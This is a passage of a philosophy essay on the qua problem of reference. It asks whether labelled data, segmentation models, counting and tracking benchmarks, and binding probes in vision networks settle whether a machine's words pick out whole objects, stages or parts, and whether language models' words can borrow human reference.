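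A drawback of the hybrid answer is that a grounding fails if the description is false. Thomasson accepts this, and gives the example of ornithologists who coin "Key sparrow" for some apparent birds in Florida that turn out to be robots planted by a birdwatcher. She thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists have accidentally named a kind of robot. I doubt that many readers will feel sure either way, and intuitions about such cases don't seem strong enough to decide between the theories.

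The more serious objection is a regress. If "echidna" got its reference with the help of "animal", how did "animal" get its own? If through another description, the same question arises about the words in that description. Papic notes that Devitt and Sterelny saw this. They concluded that some basic terms must get their reference without a description, but didn't explain how those terms avoid the qua problem. Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". A hybrid theorist could reply that a child can think of something as an animal before knowing the word, but would then have to explain what makes the child's thought a thought about animals.

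The description doesn't help at all with stages and parts. "That animal" rules out an echidna-stage only if "animal" is true of whole animals and not of animal-stages. A speaker whose word "animal" was true of stages would say "that animal" on exactly the same occasions, and Williams's stage theory shows how "the same animal" could have a matching meaning. So the sortal fixes the unit for "echidna" only if something has already fixed the unit for "animal".

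### Looking for the one right cause

The regress would never start if causes alone could settle what a term refers to. In 1983 Sterelny proposed that the speaker must be able to recognise members of the kind. Richard Miller objected in 1992 that someone who can pick out kangaroos can equally be said to pick out hopping marsupials, or tourist attractions. To fix this, Miller required that the sample produce this ability by being a kangaroo, rather than by being anything else it is.

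Miller thought that this also dealt with time-slices. According to Jutronić, he held that someone who names George acquires a disposition to think "George" when confronted with George, but not when confronted with a time-slice of him. But nobody has ever met George without meeting a time-slice of him, so these are two descriptions of the same disposition.

Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a "Qua Problem" for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, argues that the problem is an illusion. In his main example, which comes from Miller, someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks. The liquid broke it by being hot, not by being acidic, and nobody finds this mysterious. Suppose Adam meets a strange large creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". Deutsch thinks the creature likewise caused the remark by being an elephant, not by being loud or grey, so the word refers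 to elephants.

Papic's reply starts by asking what it takes for a property to be causally relevant. Deutsch doesn't say, so she uses a simple test that fits the authors he cites:

A property $F$ of a cause is relevant to an effect if the effect would not have happened had the cause lacked $F$.

Heat passes this test, since the beaker would have survived a cold liquid, but acidity fails, since hot water would also have broken it. Other properties of the situation pass too, including the thickness of the glass. This is a problem for a word, which needs one referent, but not for the beaker, since a breakage can depend on several things at once.

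When Adam names the elephant in the forest, the test counts far too many factors as relevant. He would have said nothing if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, so its size and location are relevant. So is his intention to name something. Yet the fact that the animal is an elephant might not count, because if Adam had resolved to call the next animal he met an "elephant", he would have said the same thing to a mouse.

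Deutsch could partly answer this by saying that Adam was naming a kind, and that "things in front of Adam" isn't a kind. That seems reasonable to me, but it relies on what Adam had in mind, which is what hybrid theorists already said settles the reference. It also doesn't help with stages, because an elephant is never present without an elephant-stage, so the test always gives the same result for both.

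Penelope Maddy (1984) looked for the difference inside the speaker's head. She drew on a theory that repeatedly seeing triangles builds up groups of neurons that respond to corners, and eventually a larger group that responds to whole triangles. Which thing a speaker names would then depend on which group responds. Papic explains the problem with this account. Neurons may respond to a distant cow as they usually do to horses, and we can call this a mistake only if we already know that they are detecting horses. Maddy's solution was that the neurons detect the most natural kind around, which brings in something besides causes.

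### Properties that explain the others

Reinikainen also looks for a single property in the sample, but he picks it out by what it explains. He borrows the term "super-explanatory property" from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau for a property that explains most of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. For water, it is the molecular structure, which explains the boiling point, the freezing point and why so many things dissolve in water. For cats, Reinikainen takes it to be their genetic material together with their evolutionary and individual history.

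Suppose someone points at a cat after noticing its whiskers, its hunting and its cuteness. Being a cat explains nearly all of these features, while being a mammal explains only some of them. Having whiskers doesn't explain why the animal is a cat, so "cat" refers to cats. To allow for names of wider groups, Reinikainen adds that the property must explain what the speaker perceives on that occasion. Someone who points at a cat, a trout and a beetle can ground the word "animal", because being an animal explains the features these three share.

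This is a good answer to why "cat" doesn't mean "mammal", but it works less well for why "cat" doesn't mean "Siamese cat". If the cat is Siamese, being a Siamese cat explains everything that being a cat explains, as well as the dark ears and blue eyes. So if "cat" doesn't mean "mammal" because being a mammal explains fewer of the visible features, then by the same reasoning it should mean "Siamese cat" rather than "cat". Reinikainen could reply that he only asks for a property that explains the vast majority of the features, and being a cat does that. But being a Siamese cat does too, and his solution needs exactly one property to qualify.

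Dan Ryder (2004) gave a similar answer for single neurons, which may be closer to the case of a trained network. Suppose that many encounters with horses have shaped a cell's responses. According to Jutronić, Ryder holds that whether it is a horse cell or an animal cell depends on which group of correlated features shaped it. Manes, hooves and neighing go together in horses, while moving about without being pushed goes with animals in general. In an artificial network, engineers could test which group shaped a unit by changing the training pictures and seeing whether the unit still develops.

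Reinikainen admits that none of this helps with stages. A slice of the cat and the whole cat would presumably have identical effects, he says, and he leaves the problem open. His theory doesn't seem to handle parts any better, since a cat's ear contains the same genetic material as the rest of the cat and comes from the same ancestors. We can use the explanatory property to identify what the samples have in common, but not to divide them into individuals.

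Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, doubt that the world determines even the level of kind a word refers to. To work out the level from the essence of the sample, they argue, we would have to assume that everything belongs to one hierarchy of kinds, and scientists don't classify things that way. For example, the category of Newtonian fluids belongs to both physics and chemistry. They propose instead that later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. On this view, people in the 16th century couldn't have told water from a lookalike with a different chemical composition, but their word still referred to water because chemists later worked out a description that picks it out. Later theorists might eventually settle disputes about levels this way, but they won't settle whether a word is true of stages unless they have words that are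 definitely about whole things.

Hao objects in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that this proposal leaves out any causal link between the word and what scientists observe. Her own account concerns things that nobody can point at. In 1774, Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas he called "dephlogisticated air". His theory of the gas was false, but Hao argues that he referred to oxygen, since his method isolates oxygen. Including the experiment in the description is a good way to keep a word's reference the same when the theory changes. But this settles only which substance the word refers to, and the qua problem is also about units.

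### What a perceptual state is for

Devitt and Sterelny came to hope that biology could stop the regress. If natural selection gave some perceptual state the function of representing rabbits, a grounding that involves this state would be a grounding in rabbits, without a description. Teleosemantic theories like this one explain what a state is about by its function.

The standard example is a frog. Its visual system responds when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond this is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a small pellet. Does the frog's visual state represent flies, food or small dark moving things? Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), argues that it represents what the visual system has the function of responding to, which she takes to be something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a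 pellet hasn't misperceived anything. Someone who thinks the state represents food, because eating kept the frog's ancestors alive, will say that the frog has misperceived the pellet.

Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in some bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Those in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. Southern bacteria swim the other way. If someone moves a southern bacterium north, it swims into the toxic water and dies. We could say that its magnetic sensor misrepresented where the safe water is, or that the sensor correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field and the bacterium was unlucky. As Papic notes, Dretske recognised that the sensor's evolutionary history fits both descriptions.

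Some small dark things are not flies, as the pellet shows, so a biologist has something to investigate. But whenever a frog catches a fly, it also catches a fly-stage and undetached fly parts. Catching these benefited the frog's ancestors exactly as much as catching the fly did.

Jutronić thinks that teleosemantics is the most promising approach, and expects it to explain why someone names a tiger and not part of a tiger. More sophisticated animals might support her case better than frogs do. When a wolf follows one deer through a herd, its behavior depends on which deer is which. But we could still describe the wolf as following successive stages of a single deer, and it would eat the same meal under either description. Neander limits her theory to simple sensory states, and says that getting from those to human thought is a further problem.

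### What plays the part of "that animal" in labelled data?

Devitt later wondered whether the qua problem belongs more to psychology than to philosophy. Maybe people name whole objects simply because they attend to whole objects. Even if that is true of people, we can't assume it is true of a machine.

A labelled dataset closely resembles a record of groundings. An annotator sees a photograph of a Dalmatian and labels it "dog", presumably thinking of what she sees as an animal, as the hybrid theory requires. The dataset stores the photograph and the label but not that thought, and in training only the match between the classifier's outputs and the labels counts.

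Her thought can still affect which photographs get the label. Because she has an animal in mind, she won't label a picture of an empty basket "dog", and if she has a species in mind, she may leave out foxes. So the labels can carry some of the information in "that animal species", but not the information about units.

Suppose one annotator's word "dog" is true of dogs and another's is true of dog-stages. They give the same photographs the same labels, so their datasets are identical. If engineers train a classifier on each dataset, with the same starting weights and the same procedure, the two classifiers will also be identical. Neither a classifier's internals nor its response to any photograph will depend on which annotator labelled its data.

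This doesn't prove that the two classifiers refer to the same things. Many philosophers think that reference depends partly on surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Two people who are alike inside could refer to different liquids by the word "water" because different liquids surround them. Similarly, someone could hold that the first classifier's label is about dogs and the second's is about dog-stages because of what the annotators meant. The classifiers would then be borrowing their reference from the annotators. But Kripke required a borrower to intend to use the word as the lender did, and it's hard to see what could count as such an intention in a program that only scores photographs. If a classifier doesn't borrow its reference, nothing specifies which unit its label applies to,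 as the phrase "that animal" would.

Treating training as a kind of natural selection doesn't help. Training does keep the changes that improve the match with the labels, much as selection keeps the traits that help an animal survive, but a change that improves the match with the first annotator's labels improves the match with the second's by the same amount.

Another question is how far back along the causal chain to look for the referent. Papic raises it for perception, where a neuron's response depends on an object, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. For an image classifier, the chain runs from a dog through a camera to an array of numbers. Anyone who says the label is about dogs has to explain why it isn't about a pattern in those numbers.

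### How examples can settle the level

Statistics helps more with the question of level. In "Word Learning as Bayesian Inference" (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum treated learning a new word as weighing hypotheses about its extension. If someone shows you three Dalmatians and calls each a "fep", the word could mean "dog", but then it would be quite a coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

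Their size principle makes this precise. If the examples are random draws from the things that the word is true of, then the probability of $n$ particular examples, given a hypothesis $h$ that fits all of them, is

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n,$$

where $|h|$ is the number of things in the extension. Smaller extensions make the examples more probable, and the advantage grows with every example.

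Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 dogs in the world and 10 of them are Dalmatians. Before seeing any examples, the learner thinks "dog" is 20 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian", perhaps because people more often need a word for dogs. Each Dalmatian example is 10 times as probable if the word means "Dalmatian" as it is if the word means "dog", so each one shifts the odds toward "Dalmatian" by a factor of 10.

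| Dalmatians shown | Probability if the word means "Dalmatian" | Probability if it means "dog" | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 20 to 1 for "dog" |
| one | 1/10 | 1/100 | 2 to 1 for "dog" |
| two | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 5 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |
| three | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |

Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and young children behave roughly like this. Both groups were more willing to extend a word to other kinds of dog after seeing one Dalmatian than after seeing three. The principle also suggests an answer to the Siamese cat case, since one example needn't outweigh a strong expectation that the word means "cat". But it is a theory of what a learner should conclude, not of what makes the word refer. A teacher who means "dog" but uses her own three Dalmatians as examples will mislead the learner into thinking the word means "Dalmatian".

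The calculation depends on the sampling assumption. Suppose the examples come from someone who photographs whatever walks past and then asks whether it is a fep. The three Dalmatians would have walked past regardless of what the word meant, and the answer would have been "yes" on either hypothesis, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 for "dog". Real datasets can be sampled either way. Searching the web for pictures of a "dog" is a bit like drawing from the word's extension, though popular breeds will turn up too often. Labelling every frame from a street camera is more like photographing whatever walks past.

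An ordinary image classifier doesn't use the size principle anyway. It is trained to predict the label from the photograph, not to predict which photographs would have a given label. It learns how general a label is mainly from contrasts, such as whether a poodle is also labelled "dog" or has a different label.

The size principle may seem to favor dogs over dog-stages. Suppose each of the 100 dogs has 1,000 stages that someone could photograph. Then there are 100,000 dog-stages and only 100 dogs, so "dog" is the smaller hypothesis and seems to gain a factor of 1,000 with each example.

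But this compares the probabilities of two different events, drawing a certain dog and drawing a certain stage. The learner gets a photograph, which shows one dog at one moment. If the word means "dog", the probability of that photograph is 1/100 for the dog times 1/1,000 for the moment, or 1/100,000. If the word means "dog-stage", the probability is also 1/100,000, because there are 100,000 stages. The numbers 10 and 100 in the table already assumed that we were counting dogs. So did the number of examples, because three photographs of one Dalmatian show one dog but three stages. Once we describe the evidence without assuming a unit, the two hypotheses make every photograph equally probable, so a learner who ends up favouring dogs must have favoured them from the start.

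## Can labels and behaviour show what a machine has learned to pick out?

A photograph with a yes-or-no label is among the weakest evidence a machine could get about what counts as one thing. Engineers also train systems on tasks where the right answer can depend on this, such as counting things, outlining them and following them through a video.

Suppose a ten-second clip, filmed at 30 frames a second, shows two rabbits from start to finish. That makes 300 frames. Let a rabbit-stage be a rabbit during a single frame, and suppose annotators have outlined five parts of each rabbit, such as its nose and its tail, all of which stay in view. If words like "different" work as they do in English, these are the correct answers for each candidate:

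| Question about the clip | Rabbits | Rabbit-stages | Marked parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one in the clip? | yes | yes | yes |
| How many are in each frame, added up over all the frames? | 600 | 600 | 3,000 |
| How many different ones are in the whole clip? | 2 | 600 | 10 |

The presence question has the same answer in every column. Adding up detections frame by frame separates rabbits from their parts, but not from rabbit-stages, because each frame contains exactly one stage of each rabbit. Only the last question separates all three, and a program can answer it only by tracking, which means matching each rabbit in one frame to the same rabbit in the next. The count of 600 stages also depends on the camera's frame rate. At 60 frames a second, the same two rabbits would have 1,200 frame-long stages.

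This makes a difference to the two annotators, one whose word "dog" was true of dogs and one whose word was true of dog-stages. When they labelled only whether a dog was present, they produced identical datasets, and so identical classifiers. If someone instead asks them how many different dogs each clip shows, and both count in the ordinary way, one will write 2 where the other writes 600, and networks trained on those numbers will differ.

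### What a click picks out

Some programs have to choose a unit before they can give any answer. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) presented SAM, a model from Meta that takes a click on a picture and returns a mask, the set of pixels that make up the thing at that point. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. When the model could return only one mask, it averaged the candidates, which gives a shape that fits neither.

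So they had SAM return three masks with a confidence score for each. Three was usually enough, because nested things in a picture are seldom more than three deep: a whole, a part and a subpart. The training rule is interesting here. If $m^*$ is the mask an annotator drew and $m_1, m_2, m_3$ are SAM's three attempts, the error that training reduces is

$$\min_{i} L(m_i, m^*),$$

where $L$ measures how badly a mask fits. Only the best of the three attempts counts. If the annotator outlined the shirt, SAM pays nothing for having also outlined the person. The designers trained it to keep several candidates available, and left the choice among them to the confidence scores or to whoever was using it.

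SAM 2 extended the task to video, and SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) narrows the choice with words. It accepts a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every match in an image or short video. The noun helps settle what kind of thing is meant, as "that animal" does in the hybrid theory of reference. If a user types "fish" and then gives a fish's tail as an example, the model's behaviour is undefined, and the user has to change the noun. But nouns leave some boundaries open, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. For one set of test images, Carion and colleagues had three people annotate each phrase and scored the model against whichever annotation it matched best. SAM 3 still predicts three masks for every object it tracks and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

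A name or a click can leave open which unit is meant, such as a whole object or one of its parts. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (2026) used single clicks to find out which unit SAM selects by default. In one example, a hand holding a pen splits the visible pen into two pieces, and a click on either piece selects the whole pen. Clicking several points within one component removes the ambiguity, and the mask shrinks to that component. *Segment Anything In-Context via Visual Demonstrations* (2026) compared SAM 3 with a model that takes worked examples, asking both models for objects and then for parts of them. Given only names, SAM 3 favoured common concepts and often missed the requested level. The comparison used selected pictures, so it doesn't show how often SAM 3 fails in general.

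These results suggest a preference for whole, familiar objects, though a few extra clicks can override it. They also depend on how researchers score the systems. *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons* (2026) proposes a measure under which a system can get a perfect fidelity score by tracking consistent pieces of an object when the annotator outlined the whole, so a high score on that measure wouldn't show that the system's unit is the whole object.

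The discussion so far has covered only parts, but stages become relevant with video, where SAM 3 uses two components. A detector looks at each frame separately and finds whatever matches the phrase. A tracker moves the masks from the previous frame to the objects' expected positions in the current one. The program then pairs the two sets of masks by how much they overlap and starts a new identity for each unmatched detection. In the rabbit clip, the first frame would produce two identities and every later frame would match them, so after 300 frames there would be 600 masks but still only two identities.

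Carion and colleagues kept the detector and the tracker separate because their tasks conflict. The detector has to ignore which individual it has found, while the tracker has to tell individuals apart. This makes it hard to say what "rabbit" refers to in the detector alone, because only other parts of the program treat a rabbit in one frame as the same rabbit in the next.

### Counting each animal once

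Ecologists face the problem of the rabbit clip whenever they use camera traps, which are cameras that passing animals set off. In *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) set a public challenge to identify the species in such pictures and count the individuals. Estimating a population requires the number of animals, but these cameras take pictures in bursts, so adding up the detections is likely to give the wrong number.

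Adding up detections can greatly overcount animals. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) uses images from a North Carolina project whose cameras took five photographs about a second apart, then started again if the animal was still there. The 104,464 images fall into 17,471 sequences of about six images each, so a program that added up detections could report one deer as six. The analysis left out every sequence with more than one animal, because nobody could follow individuals accurately from frame to frame.

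A popular shortcut is to take the largest number of animals in any one photograph. According to *PuTR-CouT* (2026), top entries in the competition did roughly this. It avoids counting one deer six times, but it can undercount. Suppose a burst shows two deer, then an empty clearing, then two deer again. The answer is two if the same pair has come back and four if a second pair has arrived. The number of detections in each photograph is the same either way, so no rule that uses only those numbers can be right in both cases. The program has to judge whether a deer in one photograph is the same deer as one in another, which is what Quine's linguist wanted to ask about gavagais.

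The competition gave entrants no counts to train on. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026), which describes the winning entry, explains that counting by hand would have cost too much. The entrants so had to build the unit of counting into their methods themselves. *PuTR-CouT* generates artificial tracking data and trains a network to link detections of the same animal. A survey, *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), describes a method that assigns new identity numbers only in designated regions of the picture, so that a bad match elsewhere can't add an individual to the count.

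In a system like that, a person has written part of the rule for what counts as the same deer. When the system reports two deer, the report is good evidence about what the whole program counts, but weaker evidence about what "deer" refers to in the learned part, the detector.

### How well do current models count and track?

Vision-language models are a better test, since the same trained network answers questions in words about different units. In *SVCBench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked such models "How many chairs are visible at this moment?" and "How many different chairs have appeared so far?" The first answer can go up or down as the camera moves, but the second should never fall. On questions about how many different things had appeared, across 171 videos, people scored 94.5 out of 100 and no model scored above 38.

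A count that never falls is not by itself good evidence of tracking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the questions without the videos, and its running totals hardly ever decreased, though they were mostly wrong. A model can learn from text alone that a total "so far" doesn't go down.

They also ran a test that comes very close to Quine's question. A camera turns round and round in a room that contains one bench, so the bench keeps leaving the picture and coming back. At intervals they asked how many different benches had appeared. The answer is always one. Because their scoring allows a margin of only about 5% of the true count, an answer of two gets practically nothing, and the average score is in effect the percentage of exactly correct answers:

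| | First 10 turns | By 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 71.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5 | 23.8 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to take the returning bench for a new one. A concept of benches together with a failing memory fits the scores better than a concept of appearances of benches. If "bench" were about appearances for these models, their answers should have gone up with every turn from the start, but they were right about 70% of the time during the first ten turns.

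In general, a wrong count is evidence of what a model is counting only if it is the right count of something else. In *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) made 2,600 five-second clips of still cubes or spheres filmed by a turning camera, with between 5 and 50 objects in each. Sixteen models each received ten frames per clip. A model that counted cube-stages, meaning each appearance of a cube in each frame, would answer about 50 when there were five cubes. The best model gave the exact number of objects for 27.6% of the clips, and each model repeatedly gave certain numbers of its own whatever was in the video, so the answers were not accurate counts of cubes or of cube-stages.

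When a photograph includes a mirror, the number of appearances can differ from the number of things. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses 546 pictures containing mirrors or glass, with several questions about each. In one picture, one of the cats is visible both directly and in a mirror, so the correct counts are five appearances of cats, four cats, two reflections and one cat seen both ways. A model that gets all four right has done more than find a number that happens to fit.

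The best of the 40 models tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly for 13.36% of the groups of questions. GPT-6 Astra did so for 3.38%, and five people averaged 95.98%. Gemini's counts of appearances were off by about 20% on average, and its counts of physical things by about 27%, so the extra step of deciding which appearances belong to the same thing reduces accuracy.

Part of the trouble may be working out which unit to count. When Lu and colleagues showed another model, Qwen3.8-27B, all the questions about a scene together, the share of question groups it answered entirely correctly rose from 7.37% to 23.96%. The list puts "how many appearances" next to "how many cats", which makes the difference clear. They point out, though, that the answers alone can't show which internal computation went wrong.

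These models can often match objects by appearance instead of tracking them, since a bench that looks like an earlier one is probably the same bench. Appearance doesn't help in the shell game, where someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups around. With two cups, each swap moves the ball to the other position, so a player only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) found that the models it tested did no better than guessing even with two cups. It also found that some clips in an older test gave the answer away because the cups were transparent or looked different from one another.

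More recent work has largely solved the game by changing the model's design. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, argue that an ordinary model's fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of steps in sequence, whereas tracking each swap depends on the result of the one before. They changed a pretrained model so that its results for earlier frames feed into its processing of later ones. The changed model scored 100% on one set of games, and 99% on games of 50 swaps after training on games of at most 30. Claude Opus 5.5, without that change, still made mistakes after reasoning at length.

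The model's success on longer games matters more here than its perfect score, because a model that had only memorised patterns of up to 30 swaps would fail at 50. This one has learned a general way to work out which cup was on the left earlier, which it could not do just by looking closely at the cups.

There is less evidence about parts and wholes. *PARTONOMY* (2025) tests whether a model can name an object from its parts and find the parts once it has named the object. *InstructPart* (2025) criticises many multimodal models for treating objects as indivisible, and found that even the best vision-language models had difficulty outlining the part needed for an everyday task. This difficulty fits the pen example. It is also weak evidence against the idea that "rabbit" in such a model refers to ears and feet, because the model would then be better at finding wholes than at finding the things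 its word was true of.

### "The same object" inside a network

All of this evidence comes from answers. Anyone with a network's file can also look for the relation that the answers seem to need.

Quine's speaker needs some way of telling which parts belong to one rabbit, whether "the same gavagai" means "the same rabbit" or "parts of one rabbit". A network that registered only patches of fur, and not which patches belonged together, could support neither reading.

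Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these networks represent that two parts of an image belong to the same object. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches, 1,369 of them in the main experiments. It computes a long list of numbers for each patch and revises the list at each layer using information from the other patches. Li and colleagues took networks that others had already trained, left them unchanged, and trained a small classifier, or probe, to decide from the numbers for two patches whether the patches belong to the same object. The correct answers came from outlines that people had drawn.

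A probe that gives each patch a score and adds the two scores together can't do this. Write $s$ for the score, and suppose the probe answers "same" when the sum is above some threshold $t$. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be patches of one rabbit, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ patches of another. If the probe gets both rabbits right, then

$$s(a_1)+s(a_2) > t \quad\text{and}\quad s(b_1)+s(b_2) > t.$$

Adding these shows that all four scores sum to more than $2t$. So $s(a_1)+s(b_1)$ and $s(a_2)+s(b_2)$ can't both be at or below $t$, and the probe must wrongly put at least one patch of the first rabbit together with one of the second. Comparing two patches requires multiplying their numbers, and the probe that worked best did that:

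$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\!\left(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b\right).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the lists for the two patches, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of numbers that the probe learns and uses to shorten each list, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

This probe was right 90.2% of the time on the network DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The result depended on how the network was trained. The probe scored 82.9% on CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, but only 76.3% on a network of similar size trained to fill in missing patches.

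Recognising kinds of thing doesn't explain the result, because a probe that first classified each patch, as dog or chair for example, and then compared the classes did worse. Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers the probe could tell the identical cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one thing. An engineer who asks which unit the network uses could therefore get different answers at different layers.

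A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues took the component of each patch's numbers that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then trained new classifiers on the network's output to outline things, and scored the overlap with the correct outlines from 0 to 100. For individual objects, shuffling lowered the score from 35.14 to 28.19, while giving every patch the average component for its object raised it to 37.02. Shuffling also made the network worse at the task it was originally trained on.

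This is decent evidence that the network uses something close to "belongs to the same object". Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this relation causes the better outlines. They also assume that the component separates cleanly from everything else in the patch's numbers. If it doesn't, shuffling it would have damaged other information too.

A follow-up, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), raises more doubt about what the relation is. It found that the relation weakens with distance. In one set of images, the probability that the probe grouped two patches of the same object was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Accuracy on such pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes, by 12 or 13 percentage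 points, and similarity between the patches accounted for less than half of that gap.

So the relation may be closer to "nearby and the same kind of thing" than to "the same rabbit". The two relations give different results in ordinary pictures. If a rabbit fills the frame, its nose and tail are far apart, and if two rabbits huddle together, their fur is close. The network could perhaps link the large rabbit's nose to its tail through the ear and back, but the same kind of chain would also link the two huddled rabbits. More photographs can settle which relation the network has learned, as they could with wolves and snow.

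The probes can't settle whether the unit is a rabbit or its undetached parts. Singal found that the probe groups a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it groups two patches of the whole. Two different patches are never the same thing, so the probe detects that they are parts of one thing. Quine's translator needs that same relation to make "gavagai" true of undetached parts, so the finding doesn't favour whole mugs. The probes also provide no evidence about stages, since they work on still images.

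### What it costs to keep the rival readings

Quine would answer all of these tests as he answered the case of the speaker by the path. If a machine watches the rabbit clip and answers that it shows two different rabbits, a translator can take its "rabbit" to be true of rabbit-stages and its "different" to mean "not stages of one rabbit", and the answer is still correct. Similarly, if the annotator's word "dog" is true of dog-stages and her word "different" has shifted to match, she writes 2 like everyone else, and her dataset is again identical to her colleague's. An identity number in a tracker can be read as naming one lasting rabbit or as marking 300 stages as belonging together. A probe doesn't settle the matter either, because its designers describe what it detects in words that a translator can also reinterpret.

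The tests rule out the simple rival readings, on which "rabbit" is true of rabbit stages or parts and every other word keeps its apparent meaning. They don't rule out readings that also reinterpret "same" to compensate. But the new meaning of "same" now has to work for counting in one frame and over a whole clip, for following identical cups, and for matching a cat with its reflection, and many candidates fail. For example, if "the same bench" meant "part of one unbroken appearance of a bench", a model that still counts one bench after it has left and come back would be wrong, and so would every person who took the test. As the tasks accumulate, the only meanings left for "same" are "stages of one bench" and "parts of one bench".

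That meaning relies on benches. A translator who prefers stages must still accept that the machine groups those stages by bench, and that its counts and memory follow that grouping. Both sides then agree about everything the machine keeps track of, and disagree only about whether "bench" applies to the whole series of stages or to each stage in it. This disagreement is much smaller than the one about a classifier, where nothing showed that the system grouped stages at all.

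The stage reading also has an odd consequence for identity numbers, which is that their referents keep changing. On the ordinary reading, number 1 stands for one rabbit throughout the clip. On the stage reading, it stands for a new rabbit stage 30 times a second, much as "now" stands for a new moment each time it is used. A Quinean can reply that "now" is a good word, and that complexity doesn't make a translation false. Someone who thinks reference is a real relation might give the complexity more weight, since the program uses the number the same way in every frame and nothing in the program marks the supposed change of referent.

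Interpreting a model's words as true of undetached parts is harder to defend, because a vision-language model, unlike a classifier, can answer Fodor's question of how many things in a picture are both a rabbit and an ear. A competent model should say none, but under this interpretation the correct answer would be a great many. To keep the interpretation, the translator must reinterpret "both" as well as "same", and Williams found no satisfactory way to do that.

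Tracking objects is no better than counting them at ruling out proxy functions, because a machine that follows one rabbit through a video clip also follows the universe minus that rabbit. As before, an objection to that reading has to appeal to causes.

Reinterpreting a machine's words also cannot turn its mistakes into correct answers, because it preserves the truth value of every answer. After 60 turns of the camera, Gemini-3-Flash was wrong about the bench more than two-thirds of the time, and taking its word for the bench to refer to bench-stages leaves that error rate unchanged.

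## Does a language model inherit the reference of human words?

A translator can interpret a machine's "rabbit" as true of rabbit-stages only by treating the machine's language as foreign. That seems natural for a classifier with numbered outputs. But a language model learned the word "rabbit" from text that people wrote, much of it about rabbits, so it may be using our word. On the causal theory, people borrow words from one another, and perhaps a machine can borrow them too.

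### Ants, Luke and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) compare two cases. In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a student called Luke texts that sentence after reading it in a very short article. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

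Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. But his word "Peano" has the right history, since he got it from the article, whose writer got it from other people, and so on back to Peano. If engineers train a model on the same article and it produces the same sentence, its word "Peano" has a similar history.

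On the causal theory, a language model's words can refer because the strings it receives come from people who were already using them to refer. This answers the common argument that models can't refer because they receive only strings of symbols, and no arrangement of symbols settles what the symbols are about. Compensated reinterpretations show that the arrangement doesn't settle this, but on the causal theory it doesn't have to. The model needn't know the history of its words either. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name "Peano", though he doesn't know its history and wrongly thinks it leads back to whoever proved the theorem.

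The argument also applies to common nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the remark is false, so the word must refer to beeches even when they use it.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they offer a thought experiment in favour. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and lets him reply. If he learned to use it fluently, most of us would say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. That seems right, but Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and our verdict may depend on that as much as on his fluency.

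### Can design replace intention?

Kripke said that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. A borrower must intend to use the word as the lender did. If language models have no intentions, they seem unable to borrow the reference of words.

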